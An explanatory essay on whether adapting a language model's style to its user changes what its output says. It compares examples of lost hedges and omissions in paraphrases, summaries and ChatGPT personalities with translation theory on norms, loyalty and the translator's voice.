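# Does Adapting a Language Model's Style to Its User Change What the Output Says?

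## What does it mean for a change of style to change what a text says?

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can rewrite a text in almost any style. Suppose a medical report says, "In a trial with 60 adults, the drug may have lowered blood pressure slightly," and a reader asks a model for a friendly, informal version. The model might write, "The drug might have nudged blood pressure down a bit, at least in the 60 adults who tried it." Or it might write, "Great news, this drug brings your blood pressure down!" Both versions are friendly and informal, but the second leaves out the doubt, the small effect and the 60 adults, and adds a promise about the reader's own blood pressure.

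The example is fictional, but models do make changes of this kind. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a sentence from a chest X-ray report that gave chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one possible explanation for extra empty space behind a patient's breastbone. When the small model Qwen3 (8B) paraphrased the sentence, it stated as fact that the disease had caused the space. A clinician who relied on the paraphrase could start treating a disease that the radiologist had only called possible.

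An output's source is the text whose content it should convey. A commitment is anything a reader could hold the source to, such as a fact, a degree of certainty, a quantity, the group that a finding covers, or who made a claim. Fidelity is the degree to which an output keeps the source's commitments, given some shared understanding of which changes the writer may make.

### How a model takes on a user's style

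Personalization means adapting a model's output to one user, based on stated preferences, past writing or conversation history. The simplest way is to tell the model what the user likes. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) describes custom instructions, in which users state their role and preferred tone, and a memory that carries details between conversations. ChatGPT also added menu settings for warmth and enthusiasm in December 2025, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) write in *When Personalization Misleads* that personalization through the prompt is the dominant approach because it is cheap and scales easily, and that companies often switch it on by default.

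A second way is to show the model examples of the user's writing. Anthropic's *Tailor Claude's responses to your personal style* announced a feature that builds a custom style from uploaded samples. According to Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills*, these custom styles are becoming "skills", which a user activates with a typed command. If a user has a long history of writing, software can instead retrieve a few relevant texts and add them to the prompt.

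Developers can also train the model further on the user's writing, which changes some of its parameters. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), this training needs a lot of data from each user, can overfit to that user's patterns, and costs much more than prompting or retrieval. The fourth way, activation steering, leaves the parameters unchanged and pushes the output toward a chosen trait by adding a vector to the model's internal activations as it generates text.

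Most of these methods carry content along with style, because a person's old emails have topics as well as a tone. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Profiles to Steering Vectors*, point out that retrieval usually selects past texts by similarity of subject, so it can bring in irrelevant content while giving weak evidence of how the user writes. They see a related problem in steering, where a vector computed from a user's past texts can retain what they call semantic residue, and the model may then imitate the user's topics. So a method aimed only at style can change content even when the requested style is not hard to produce.

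### A source text, or only the facts

Users now commonly request a particular style when a model translates, rewrites or summarizes a source text. For example, ChatGPT Translate, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, has presets that make a translation more business formal, adapt it for an academic audience or simplify it as if for a child, according to Slator's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Translate*. The basic way to check the output in all these tasks is to compare it with the source and see which claims remain unchanged. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, did this for 4,900 summaries by ten models and found that most of the models stated results more broadly than the original papers did, even when explicitly told to be accurate.

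Open question answering has no source text to check an answer against. OpenAI's help page on ChatGPT's personalities, a set of preset styles, shows how each would answer the same question. A user whose message has gone unanswered for an hour asks, "Am I overthinking this?" The Professional personality replies that the user probably is. The Efficient one replies that "without more data you cannot conclude anything." Only the Professional reply gives a verdict, although OpenAI writes on the same page that a personality "only guides how ChatGPT communicates." A critic couldn't call either reply unfaithful to a source and would have to argue about which one fits the evidence.

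Omissions are harder still to judge without a source. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* presents the warmth and enthusiasm settings as a way to "keep the same capabilities, but adjust the vibe", and illustrates them with tips for a job interview. The less warm sample recommends researching the company and confirming logistics; the warmer one has neither tip. If both were summaries of one article on interviews, the warmer one would have lost two recommendations. As free-standing advice it is merely shorter, and nobody can list everything that good advice had to include. (These are illustrations on a help page, so they are no evidence of how often the setting has this effect.)

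The two kinds of task therefore need different tests, and the tests can disagree. A faithful translation of a false sentence is still false, and an unfaithful revision can be more accurate than its source. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models single paragraphs from research papers and asked for revisions that would hold up under peer review. GPT-6-astra retracted at least one claim in about 40% of the paragraphs that analyzed results. Each retraction is unfaithful to the original paragraph. But when two PhD students checked the model's rewrites against the full papers, they found that most of the retractions corrected overstated claims or explanations. A researcher who mixed the two standards could score the same sentence as an error or as an improvement.

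For question answering, the standard is a correct answer. Sun and colleagues count a personalization-induced hallucination when the model answers a factual question correctly without the user's information and incorrectly with it. That definition works only for questions whose answers should be the same for everybody. If a user asks what to cook tonight, the answer should depend on their allergies.

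### Where style ends and content begins

*From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger, 2021) starts from the usual distinction between content, which is what a text conveys, and style, which is how the text conveys it. Style transfer relies on this distinction, since a system should change a chosen stylistic attribute, preserve the content and produce text that reads as if a person had written it. In terms of commitments, a change is purely stylistic if it doesn't add, remove or alter any commitment of the source. Otherwise it is a change of content, even if the person who asked for it called it a change of style.

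The logician Gottlob Frege drew a similar line. He used "colouring" for differences between expressions that do not affect whether a sentence is true, such as the difference between "dog" and "cur". Sander (2019), in *Two Misconstruals of Frege's Theory of Colouring*, sorts Frege's examples into purely aesthetic colourings, hints that communicate something, and colourings that do not communicate. For example, "she has still not arrived" is true whenever "she has not arrived" is, but "still" hints that somebody expected her. A rewrite that drops "still" states the same facts but loses a hint the reader may have needed.

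Politeness is a fairly mild case of the same difficulty. Troiano and colleagues illustrate a shift from formal to informal with "Please, let us know of your needs" and "What do you want?" Both are requests for the same information, but the first also sounds like an offer of help, and the second could come from someone who is annoyed. Some words can also express either politeness or doubt. "You may want to check the dose" can be a real suggestion or a courteous way of telling a colleague that the dose is wrong, so making the sentence blunter requires choosing between those meanings.

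Hedging, the use of words like "may" and "suggests" to mark uncertainty, is much harder to classify as style or content, because researchers disagree about which it is. The prompt for confident academic prose in *Style over Substance* (2026) calls for fewer hedges and more expressions of certainty, but ends with the instruction "Do not alter the substantive strength or scope of the scientific claims." It is hard to see how a model could fully obey both instructions when a hedge is part of the claim. The rewriting prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) likewise has the model change how confident an answer sounds while preserving its meaning, on the ground that "we are only adjusting the tone". Belem and colleagues instead treat expressed certainty as part of what a rewrite should preserve, separate from whether the claim is true.

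Their view is the better default, since people act differently on "may cause" and "causes". But some hedges are unnecessary. Liao and colleagues found that a careful reader didn't need most of the qualifications GPT-6-astra had added without support in the paragraph. An editor could presumably cut many such phrases from human prose without losing anything. So a missing hedge is a reason to look more closely, and it becomes a loss when the remaining text claims more than the source did.

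A request to change a text's emotional tone can permit some change in meaning, and it can be unclear how much. In *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025) define content preservation as keeping whatever content the requested shift does not account for. They use "attribute" as a broader term than "style", to include shifts that affect meaning, such as negative to positive. In one test item, they rewrote a headline about the president of China having lunch with the Brazilian president in a positive tone. The deliberately wrong version replaces the Brazilian president with the Brazilian first lady. In the version meant to preserve the content, the two leaders "strengthen important ties over lunch", though the original headline doesn't mention ties. Under a loose standard, that phrase counts as part of the requested positive tone, but a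 news editor would probably call it an unsupported claim.

*Contextualizing Variation in Text Style Transfer Datasets* (2021) distinguishes two ways style and content can be connected. Turning a negative review into a positive one keeps most of the details but changes the meaning. Rewriting expert prose for lay readers can keep the meaning but tends to lose details, because specialist sentences are hard to reproduce in full. A single score for how much content was kept would not show which of these had happened.

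Irony also makes texts hard to compare, because the literal wording no longer shows what the writer is committed to. In OpenAI's samples, the Cynical personality answers a question about teaching a raccoon to use a tennis racket with "yes, technically", provided that "teach" means wasting several months of one's life. Comparing only the literal answers would record a yes, though most readers will take it as a no. A literal comparison can also record a false claim where nobody is misled, as when the same personality remarks that plants, by eating sunlight, are "frankly showing off".

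No definition settles all these cases in advance, because which changes are allowed depends on the setting. For example, a summary for children may drop a dosage table that a translated consent form must keep.

### Why readers rarely notice

People who translate a menu or a letter with ChatGPT Translate usually cannot read the original, and people ask for summaries to avoid reading the whole document. Neither group will compare the output with the source, so they will not notice a lost commitment. Even a writer who has the source sees only the styled output and cannot compare it with the neutral output, which is what the same model would have produced from the same source with no style request.

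It is hard to tell from the output alone that a qualification has been removed. "This drug brings your blood pressure down" is a complete and grammatical sentence, and nothing in it shows that the original included "may" and "slightly". If the output is also in a style the reader likes, the reader has less reason to check it against the original. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) write in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* that many users recognize the feel of model prose, but fewer realize how it shapes their conclusions. In one of their examples, a grammar edit removed the "perhaps" from a student's verdict on self-driving cars.

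Persistent settings make this worse. A user who chooses extra warmth in ChatGPT gets it in later chats too, and may well have forgotten the choice by the time it matters. However, OpenAI notes that when a user asks for a piece of writing such as an email draft, ChatGPT follows the instructions and context for that piece, and not necessarily the selected personality.

### The question in testable form

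To provide the comparison that the reader lacks, an evaluator can run the same model on the same source twice, once with the style request and once without, keep everything else the same, and check both outputs against the source. For activation steering, the unadapted run sets the steering strength, the number that fixes how far the activations move, to zero. For further training, it uses the model as it was before training on the user's texts.

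Checking only the styled output would overstate the effect of style, because paraphrasing alone can change what a text says. Belem and colleagues found that plain paraphrasing changed the expressed certainty of 37.5% to 64% of single-sentence scientific findings, depending on the model. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figure was 48.1%, and it rose to 74.8% when they asked the model to rewrite the sentence as *The New York Times* might report it. Only the difference, about 27 percentage points, can be an effect of the news style.

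The neutral output is only a baseline, because it has a style of its own. OpenAI describes ChatGPT's Default personality as "clear and neutral", but its sample answer on whether ants farm fungi opens with "Yep".

A request for a change of style may also include something else that affects the content. Liao and colleagues found that no model added unsupported qualifications when asked only to polish a text, but asking for a scientifically accurate paragraph was enough to produce them. A user who asks for an "authoritative" or "publication-ready" style may unintentionally trigger a review of the claims. In question answering, the addition is information about the user. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) run each question under four conditions (no user context, a profile, retrieved memories, and both) to trace a change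 to one component. *VIBE-Bench* (2026) similarly includes a baseline in which the model sees only the current query.

Finally, the count has to include both losses and gains, because almost any change to a prompt will alter some outputs, for better or worse. The definition that Sun and colleagues use covers answers that were right without the user's information and wrong with it, so by itself it leaves out answers that went from wrong to right. Similarly, when a model restates a source, the styled version will sometimes keep a "may" that the neutral version dropped. Style reduces fidelity only if, over many sources, the losses outnumber the gains by more than chance would produce.

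## What does a translation owe its source?

An evaluator has to know which changes are losses before counting losses and gains. Translators and their critics have argued about this for more than two centuries. The most useful idea from that debate is the norm, an expectation shared by people in a given setting about what counts as a proper translation.

### Moving the reader or moving the writer

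In *On the Different Methods of Translating*, a lecture he gave in Berlin in June 1813, the German theologian Friedrich Schleiermacher argued that a translator must either leave the writer in place and bring the reader closer, or leave the reader in place and bring the writer closer. According to *Schleiermacher and the Problem of Blendlinge* (Pym, 1995), many later theories have echoed this argument.

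When translating the Roman historian Tacitus into German, a translator who moves the reader tries to give Germans the impression that the Latin makes on an educated German who reads it well but never forgets that it is foreign. The result will sound a little strange. A translator who moves the writer produces what Tacitus would have written if he had been a German writing for Germans. Schleiermacher thought a translator had to pick one method and keep to it, because if the two were mixed, the writer and the reader would probably never meet.

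He preferred to move the reader toward the author. He argued mainly that people's thoughts take shape in their native language, so a translator cannot separate Tacitus's thoughts from their Latin and express them as if he had thought in German. The question of what Tacitus would have written as a German therefore has no answer, and a translator who tries to answer it has nothing to check the result against. In philosophy, where each language has its own system of concepts, he saw no way of telling "how the wildest arbitrariness can be kept within limits". In comedy, the translator would have to cut or replace whatever the German audience had no words for. He conceded that his own method risks stiff prose, and that it requires a flexible language and a public that already wants foreign works.

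The argument is much weaker for texts about external facts. Schleiermacher himself separated translation proper from interpreting in business dealings, and said the difficulty arises where obvious objects and facts don't determine the words. The number of adults in a drug trial doesn't depend on the language of the report. A translator can presumably adapt that report extensively for its reader and still get the number right.

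### Toury's account of norms

Gideon Toury (1995), in *The Nature and Role of Norms in Translation*, asked instead what translators in a particular culture do and how the people around them judge it. He places social constraints on a scale from rules, which are close to absolute, to idiosyncrasies, which are one person's habits. Norms fill the wide space between them. Some are nearly as binding as rules, and others are barely more than personal taste. Constraints can also move along the scale over time. One translator's habit can catch on and become a norm, and an old norm can weaken until only a few people follow it.

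A norm applies only where translators have a real alternative, since nobody needs a norm for what they cannot avoid. Translators who break a norm risk a sanction, which can be as light as an editor's revisions or as heavy as losing their standing as translators. In *A Handful of Paragraphs on 'Translation' and 'Norms'*, Toury uses sanctions to distinguish norms from conventions, which he considers too vague to guide or judge a particular decision.

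A translation has to work as a text in its new language, and it also has to represent a text that already exists in another. These requirements often conflict, and Toury calls the basic choice between them the initial norm. A translator who submits to the norms of the source text, and through them to those of its language and culture, pursues adequacy. A translator who submits to the norms of the receiving culture pursues acceptability. For a stricter definition, he cites the scholar Itamar Even-Zohar: an adequate translation reproduces the source's textual relationships without breaching the basic system of the target language. (Researchers in machine translation use "adequacy" for how much of the meaning survives. That is a different property, and "accuracy" is a clearer name for it.)

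Toury's adequacy is close to what Schleiermacher meant by moving the reader toward the writer, and acceptability is close to moving the writer toward the reader. Schleiermacher warned against mixing the two, but Toury expected every real translation to mix them. He still kept them separate in theory, because researchers could not otherwise describe how one compromise differs from another.

Other norms are more specific. Preliminary norms apply before translation begins. They cover translation policy, meaning which texts a culture imports, and directness, meaning whether a translator may work from an existing translation in a third language and must disclose it. Operational norms guide decisions during translation. Toury's matricial norms concern how much of the source appears, in what order, and how the text is divided, while textual-linguistic norms concern the choice of words and phrasing.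 Leaving the dosage table out of a translated consent form is a matricial decision, and changing "may cause" to "causes" is a textual-linguistic one. Both lose a commitment, but someone comparing the two texts will notice the missing table much sooner.

Even a translator who aims for complete adequacy will depart from the source in places. Toury calls these departures shifts and treats them as a universal of translation. Some are obligatory. For example, English "you" has to become either the familiar *du* or the formal *Sie* in German, so the translator must decide how close the speakers are even if the English leaves it open. Norms usually guide that decision. Most shifts in human translation, however, are avoidable. An evaluator therefore can't treat every difference from the source as an error, but can rarely excuse one just because some change was necessary.

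Equivalence is the traditional name for what a translation shares with its source. Toury holds that norms determine what kind of equivalence a translation has, and how much. On this view, equivalence is whatever relation translators in a given time and place maintained, and it can differ between legal contracts and children's books.

A group can also approve of some behaviour more than other behaviour it tolerates. Toury shows this with a graph borrowed from the sociologist Jay Jackson, which plots a group's approval or disapproval against a range of behaviour. Suppose the behaviour is the number of explanatory footnotes in a translated novel. Approval might peak at five, stay positive up to thirty and then turn negative. The height of the curve gives the norm's intensity, and the stretch above zero gives the range that the group tolerates. For changes to the dose in a medical leaflet, the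 curve would presumably be high at zero changes and negative everywhere else.

Nobody can observe a norm directly, so researchers infer norms from regularities in translations and from what people say about them. Toury asked dozens of people to put three Hebrew translations of Hemingway's story "The Killers", from 1955, 1973 and 1988, in chronological order. They all gave the same wrong order, placing the 1988 version before the 1973 one. Three texts have six possible orders, so chance can't explain the agreement. The participants evidently shared a sense of how Hebrew literary translators wrote in each period. Toury attributes their mistake to the two later versions, which he says did not fit the expectations of their own time. He calls this a pseudo-experiment, which is fair, but it suggests that people can recognize a norm from the text alone.

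### What readers expect and what translators owe

Describing how translators behave doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to behave that way. In *From 'is' to 'ought'* (2017, first published in 1993), Andrew Chesterman tries to connect description to evaluation. He distinguishes expectancy norms from professional norms. Expectancy norms concern the form of the finished translation and come from what its prospective readers expect. Professional norms concern the translator's work, and there are three: accountability (answering to the people involved), communication (making the exchange between them succeed) and relation (keeping a suitable connection between the translation and its source).

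Chesterman derives norms for how translators ought to work from how they do work. He first describes what translators in general tend to do under given conditions, then singles out the competent professionals, whose strategies he takes to be rational. Those strategies establish the norms. But it is hard to decide who is competent without already assuming the norms. Toury is more sceptical of would-be authorities. He notes that graduates of translation programmes have often had to forget much of what their teachers taught them before they could work in the profession.

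Christiane Nord's *Function plus Loyalty* (2007) starts from skopos theory, formulated by Hans Vermeer in the 1970s, in which the purpose of a translation determines how to translate. Nord quotes one critic's charge that this principle produces "mercenary experts" who will serve any purpose for pay. Her remedy is loyalty, the translator's responsibility to the source's author, the client and the reader. Loyalty limits the purposes a translator may accept, because the translator must not reverse the author's intentions.

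Loyalty means taking each party's expectations into account and explaining any departure from them. It doesn't require meeting all of them, which would be impossible if they conflict. In *Scopos, Loyalty, and Translational Conventions*, Nord describes this as a duty not to deceive. Readers rely on conventions when they read a translation, so a translator who breaks one has to tell them what has changed and why.

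Nord contrasts loyalty with fidelity. She defines fidelity as a similarity of wording or style between two texts, which is narrower than keeping the source's commitments. One of her examples is the Greek word *porneia*, whose meanings in the New Testament include prostitution, incest and marriage with heathens. A translator who always writes "fornication" is faithful in Nord's sense, but distorts Paul's appeal to the Corinthians and so is disloyal both to him and to readers who think they are getting a true account of it. The translation also fails to keep the source's commitments, because it changes what Paul was forbidding.

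### One verse under two norms

Two norms can lead to different translations of the same sentence, as with Mark 2:28 in the New Testament. A widely used English version has "the Son of Man is Lord even of the Sabbath". In 1999 Nord and her husband, the New Testament scholar Klaus Berger, published a German translation in which the Son of Man (Jesus) "has the right to interpret the Sabbath in favour of the humans", in Nord's English rendering.

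The familiar version, "Lord of the Sabbath", is right if a translator must stay as close as possible to the words of the source, and the new one is then commentary. A reviewer in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* objected on these grounds, and accused translators who do not translate literally of acting as masters of the word when they should be its servants. The new version has the advantage if a translator must make the writer's meaning clear to modern readers, who may well take "Lord of the Sabbath" to mean that Jesus could abolish the Sabbath law. Nord argues that in the Greek of the time, being lord of a law meant having the competence and right to interpret it.

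The two versions differ in meaning, because "Lord" leaves the extent of the authority open and "has the right to interpret" narrows it. The phrase "in favour of the humans" has no counterpart in the literal version and seems to come from the previous sentence, which says that the Sabbath was made for the good of human beings. The reviewer's norm rules out moving an idea from one sentence to another, but Nord's norm allows it if it helps readers follow the argument.

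Part of this dispute is factual and doesn't depend on norms. Scholars can look for other examples of Greek writers of the period using the phrase for interpreting a law. If those writers didn't use it that way, the 1999 version fails by Nord's standard, because it misleads readers about what the original writer meant.

### Can a norm excuse any change?

A sceptic might say that if a translation is faithful only relative to a norm, fidelity is worthless, because a translator caught changing the meaning can always appeal to some norm that allows the change.

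That is true if translators may choose their norm afterwards. If they have to state it beforehand, anyone with both texts can check whether they broke it. A translator who promises to keep every quantity and then writes "many adults" for "60 adults" has broken the promise, even if the sentence reads well. The sceptic also needs a norm to make the complaint, because, in a remark Toury quotes, "without a norm, all deviations are meaningless".

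Toury warns that translators often write down their intentions only when the work is finished, and that people who state norms usually have an interest in promoting them. He recommends comparing such statements with what translators actually do. Chesterman (2017), in *A note on norms and evidence*, also treats norms as testable hypotheses, and counts criticism of norm-breaking as evidence that a norm has force. By that standard, the hostile newspaper review is evidence that some German readers expected a literal Bible.

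Some translations are wrong under any reasonable norm. Pym (2014), in *Exploring Translation Theories*, considers how to translate "Tory", a member of Britain's Conservative Party. A translator might keep the word and add a footnote, write "the main right-wing party", substitute a conservative party from the reader's own country, or drop the word because the text isn't about politics. Each choice follows from a defensible idea of what translation is for. But a translator who thinks Tories belong to the extreme left is wrong, and colleagues can correct the error without any theory.

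Toury also answers the charge of relativism. He writes that bad translations exist, although ideas of what makes them bad change, and that by today's norms even the King James Bible is not a very good translation. Several norms can coexist in one society without anarchy, he argues, because they differ in status and a translator who picks an unpopular one takes a risk.

A translator could announce a bad norm, such as treating hedges and quantities as optional, and then follow it perfectly. Readers who knew about the policy could at least choose another translation, but explaining it in a preface doesn't protect those who skip the preface. Nord claims that once translators have explicitly defined their purpose, critics can judge only whether they achieved it. This seems too generous, and it is hard to reconcile with her own view that loyalty limits which purposes are acceptable.

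### Who sets the norm

*How are translation norms negotiated?* (Hu, 2020) examines the translation of official documents in Chinese institutions and argues that translators help establish norms by weighing risks on both the source and the target side. When Hu asked about guidance, one answer was "It's my strategy. But not a written rule". Another was that it depends on what kind of faithfulness one wants to pursue. Even for official documents, then, translators may have to work out much of the norm themselves.

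Schreiber (2006) reports in *Loyalität und Literatur* that Erich Prunč and Ulrich Kautz have proposed adding loyalty to the translator to Nord's three kinds of loyalty. A more recent framework adds "translator norms", which are expectations about translators as individuals and often apply when somebody decides whom to hire. People can mistake a local custom of this kind for a universal requirement. One likely example is the expectation that people should translate only into their native language.

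### A user's preference as an expectancy norm

These theories concern human translators, and Toury, Chesterman and Nord do not apply them to a language model's style settings in these works. Schleiermacher provides some precedent for doing so. He observed that people translate even within their own language when they restate the words of someone with a different temperament, though he thought this too fleeting to need rules. Rules are easier to justify when a model restates whole documents for people who will never see the originals.

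A user who asks for short, informal answers creates an expectation about the form of the output, much as a readership does in Chesterman's account of expectancy norms. The user can also impose sanctions by rejecting the draft or switching to another product. The comparison is imperfect because norms are shared, and one person's taste lies near the idiosyncratic end of Toury's scale. However, Toury treats extreme idiosyncrasies as "groups-of-one", and many preferences are not idiosyncratic. For example, someone who selects ChatGPT's Professional personality is choosing from options that OpenAI wrote for everybody.

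The model also has a duty to the source, which Chesterman calls the relation norm. It can often meet this duty and still satisfy the user, as when a friendly version of the drug report keeps its uncertainty and its mention of the 60 adults. The two conflict when the model can't satisfy the user without changing what the source commits to, for example when the user wants no hedges and the source uses "may".

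In such a conflict the user's side has an advantage, because a wrong tone is much easier to notice than a missing "may". Human translators face a similar imbalance. Toury points out that critics and prize committees may judge a translation without opening the original, and that a society may accept or even prefer this. Under those conditions, translators who neglect acceptability receive most of the sanctions. A developer who adjusts a model using users' ratings presumably faces the same pressure.

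Nord's duty not to deceive suggests what to do when both claims can't be met. If a model removes a hedge because the user dislikes hedges, it should add a short note that the source presents the statement only as a possibility.

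## Whose voice does a translation carry?

Even a strict norm leaves many decisions to the translator. Someone who promises to keep every fact of an English novel in German must still choose between *warum* and the slightly more elevated *weshalb* for "why", and the English word doesn't determine which. Over several hundred pages, such decisions can add up to a recognizable way of writing. A speaker's voice consists of the traces they leave in a text, and an evaluator needs to know whether a translator's voice counts as a departure from the source.

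### The second voice in a translated novel

Theo Hermans (1996) begins *The Translator's Voice in Translated Narrative* with the example of Boris Yeltsin speaking through an interpreter. Listeners wanted to know what Yeltsin had to say, and the interpreter's voice was at most a minor distraction. Readers of a translated novel similarly assume that the narrator is addressing them directly. Hermans argues that the translator's voice is also in the text, and that readers can notice it in three kinds of place.

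Sometimes the translation's readers lack knowledge that the author took for granted, so the translator adds a note. Sometimes the text refers to its own language. In his chapter in Riccardi's *Translation Studies* (2002), Hermans mentions an essay in which the philosopher Jacques Derrida writes that he is trying to respond in French. The English translation makes the same statement in English, where it is plainly untrue. Sometimes the context restricts the wording so much that no substitute works, which Hermans calls contextual overdetermination.

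His main example of such a passage comes from *Max Havelaar*, a Dutch novel that Eduard Douwes Dekker published under a pen name in 1860. The hero's wife has the initials E.H.V.W., and the couple recall an old joke that reads them as *eigen haard veel waard*, a proverb close to "there's no place like home". A translator would normally invent an English proverb and change the initials to fit. But Dekker's own wife had the same initials, and the book depends on the link between her and the character. The English translators of 1927 and 1967 both left the proverb in Dutch and added a note. The Dutch phrase reminds English readers that the English words around it are a translator's, not Dekker's.

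Hermans concludes that the translator's voice is "always there", although he accepts that many translations hide it completely. The Dutch proverb shows that a translator also chose the words on all the other pages, but not that those words reflect a personal style, which a researcher could establish only by comparing translators. The fact that a translator chose the words is enough to matter for fidelity, because any of those choices can alter a commitment, whether or not a reader could recognize who made it.

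### The invisible translator

Most people expect translators to go unnoticed. Hermans cites the "honest spokesperson" norm, Brian Harris's name for the demand that an interpreter restate the original without adding, omitting or distorting anything. He notes that people say they have read Dostoevsky when they have read a translation and forgotten the translator's name. Hermans thinks this habit serves a purpose, because translation can multiply voices and meanings, and the belief that it is transparent preserves the original author's authority.

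Lawrence Venuti attacked the same ideal in *The Translator's Invisibility* (1995). He argued that English-language reviewers praise a translation when it reads as fluently as if the author had written it in English. That fluency takes a great deal of rewriting, and the better the translator does it, the less readers suspect it. They then believe they are reading the foreign author, when the text is full of their own culture's values. Venuti calls this kind of translation domestication. He prefers foreignizing translation, which lets the reader feel that the text comes from elsewhere. Schleiermacher described essentially the same choice, but Venuti treats it as political.

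Stuart Gilbert's English version of Albert Camus's *L'Étranger* shows how domestication works. In the French, the narrator remarks that he didn't notice at first that another man was addressing him with the familiar *tu*. English has no equivalent, so Gilbert made the man say "old boy" and the narrator remark that he hardly noticed it. Linda Pillière, in *Style and Voice*, discusses the passage as a case of domestication that gives the book a British flavour. English readers can't tell that the original depended on a pronoun, but Gilbert kept the point of the exchange, which is that the man becomes familiar and the narrator barely notices.

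Venuti is right that smoothness is no evidence that a translation is faithful, though it is no evidence of distortion either. A foreignizing translator still shapes the text by deciding which oddities to keep and how odd they should sound in English.

### Counting a translator's habits

Hermans's examples are places where the translator's presence is unavoidably visible. Mona Baker (2000), in *Towards a Methodology for Investigating the Style of a Literary Translator*, looked for signs of the translator in ordinary sentences. She opens with an anecdote about a Czech author who, accused of changing his style, replied that he had changed his translator. She asked whether literary translators have distinctive styles of their own, which is a separate question from whether they convey the author's style well. She looked for repeated habits, including unconscious ones, and compared them to a thumbprint.

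Baker used the Translational English Corpus, a searchable collection of texts translated into English, to compare Peter Bush, who translated from Spanish and Portuguese, with Peter Clark, who translated from Arabic. She measured how varied their vocabulary was, how long their sentences were, and how often and in what forms they used the verb "say". Clark's translations had a less varied vocabulary and shorter sentences, and they used "say" much more often.

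These differences may come from the original texts rather than the translators, because Bush and Clark translated different authors from different languages. If Clark's authors wrote short sentences and kept repeating the ordinary Arabic verb for "say", a translator with no stylistic habits could have produced similar counts.

Gabriela Saldanha (2005), in *Style of translation*, reduced the problem by comparing Bush with Margaret Jull Costa, who also translates from Spanish and Portuguese. Saldanha later defined translator style as a way of translating that feels recognizable across several of the translator's works, differs from the way others translate, forms a coherent pattern, serves some discernible function, and cannot be explained purely by the author, the source text or the constraints of the language. Baker's comparison could not establish the last of these conditions.

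Marion Winters went further and compared two German translations of F. Scott Fitzgerald's *The Beautiful and Damned*, by Hans-Christian Oeser and Renate Orth-Guttmann, both published in 1998. She examined their loan words, reporting verbs and modal particles, small words such as *doch* that convey a speaker's attitude. Since the author, source, target language and year are the same, a consistent difference must come from the translators or perhaps their editors. But one book cannot show whether a translator's habit persists in others. *日本小説の英訳本における翻訳者の文体的特徴*, a study of Japanese fiction in English, also keeps the author constant and varies the translator.

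Winters profiled Oeser using this work and a long interview. Oeser likes to begin a sentence with something other than its subject, which in German puts the verb before the subject. He prefers elevated words where they fit, makes dialogue colloquial, and avoids the optional *dass* ("that"). He also stays as close to the source as he can and calls himself a fanatic for literalness, so a translator can have a strong voice without translating loosely.

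Later work has loosened the definition. In *Customization, Personalization and Style in Literary Machine Translation*, Kenny and Winters (2024) object that Saldanha's second condition would exclude any habit that two translators share. In *Towards a more comprehensive theoretical framework for translator style*, Rui Sun agrees and adds that a translator's style can change over a career.

Hermans had a more basic objection, which Baker (2022) recounts in *On the folly of first impressions*. He saw little value in just spotting a translator's "linguistic tics" and thought they mattered because they show that the translator's position and ideology enter the text. Baker now accepts that her study missed this. Some habits do reveal a position, but a preference for *weshalb* does not seem to express any ideology.

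### When a machine writes the first draft

Some translators now correct a machine's draft instead of translating from scratch, a practice known as post-editing. Kenny and Winters (2020), in *Machine translation, ethics and the literary translator's voice*, tested how post-editing affects the voice of Oeser, a translator whose voice researchers already knew well. They ran 92 sentences of *The Beautiful and Damned* through the translation program DeepL. Oeser then had to edit the German to his usual publishable standard without looking at his own 1998 translation.

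Kenny and Winters set aside the corrections Oeser had to make because of German grammar or an obvious mistranslation, and concentrated on inverted word order, colloquial dialogue and elevated vocabulary. In 36 places, Oeser kept machine wording that was less typical of him than his 1998 solution. For example, he accepted the ordinary *Mondlicht* for "moonlight", where he had written the poetic *Mondenschein* in 1998. In 38 places, he changed the machine's wording toward his own style. For example, he changed *warum* to *weshalb*, a preference he described in a comment as one of his quirks. Of these 38 changes, 21 matched his 1998 translation and 17 were new.

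By this count, the 1998 version had 57 of the features (the 36 he lost and the 21 he restored) and the post-edited version had 38, a third fewer. Kenny and Winters call the calculation crude and conclude only that post-editing somewhat dampened his voice.

Even that may be too strong. They had picked the excerpt because Oeser's 1998 translation of it was unusually dense in his typical features, so a new translation from scratch would probably have had fewer of them too. The count also leaves out places where DeepL happened to write as Oeser would. In *Duel with DeepL*, Oeser (2020) offers another explanation, that his vocabulary has become poorer over the years. With one translator and no unaided translation from 2019, the experiment cannot rule this out. Still, Oeser also describes how a machine draft could reduce a translator's typical features, by channeling his creative energy along "predefined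 paths" that may not suit his own way of writing.

Oeser's work on a whole novel avoids the gap of two decades. He post-edited a DeepL translation of Christopher Isherwood's *The World in the Evening* for a German publisher, and Kenny and Winters compared the result with twelve of his other translations from about the same time. DeepL had never used *weshalb*, but Oeser substituted it for *warum* 19 times. That is about 18 uses per 100,000 words, compared with 24 in his other translations and 7 in literature originally written in German. *Mark my keywords* (Winters and Kenny, 2023) analyses the novel's vocabulary more widely and concludes that Oeser asserts his style through such edits. His voice evidently survived, though he had to revise almost every sentence. Nobody can tell how much of it was lost, because he never translated that novel unaided.

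### A voice is not an error

*Warum* and *weshalb* both mean "why", so none of those 19 substitutions changed what Isherwood's characters were asking. A fidelity test that penalized every difference in wording would have given Oeser a lower score for his personal style.

Some of DeepL's sentences in the Fitzgerald excerpt changed the content, including two that don't sound like anyone in particular. Fitzgerald wrote of a man who was "a relief from younger men", and DeepL made him a relief *for* younger men. It also changed "I rather like Rachael" to say that the speaker likes Rachael better.

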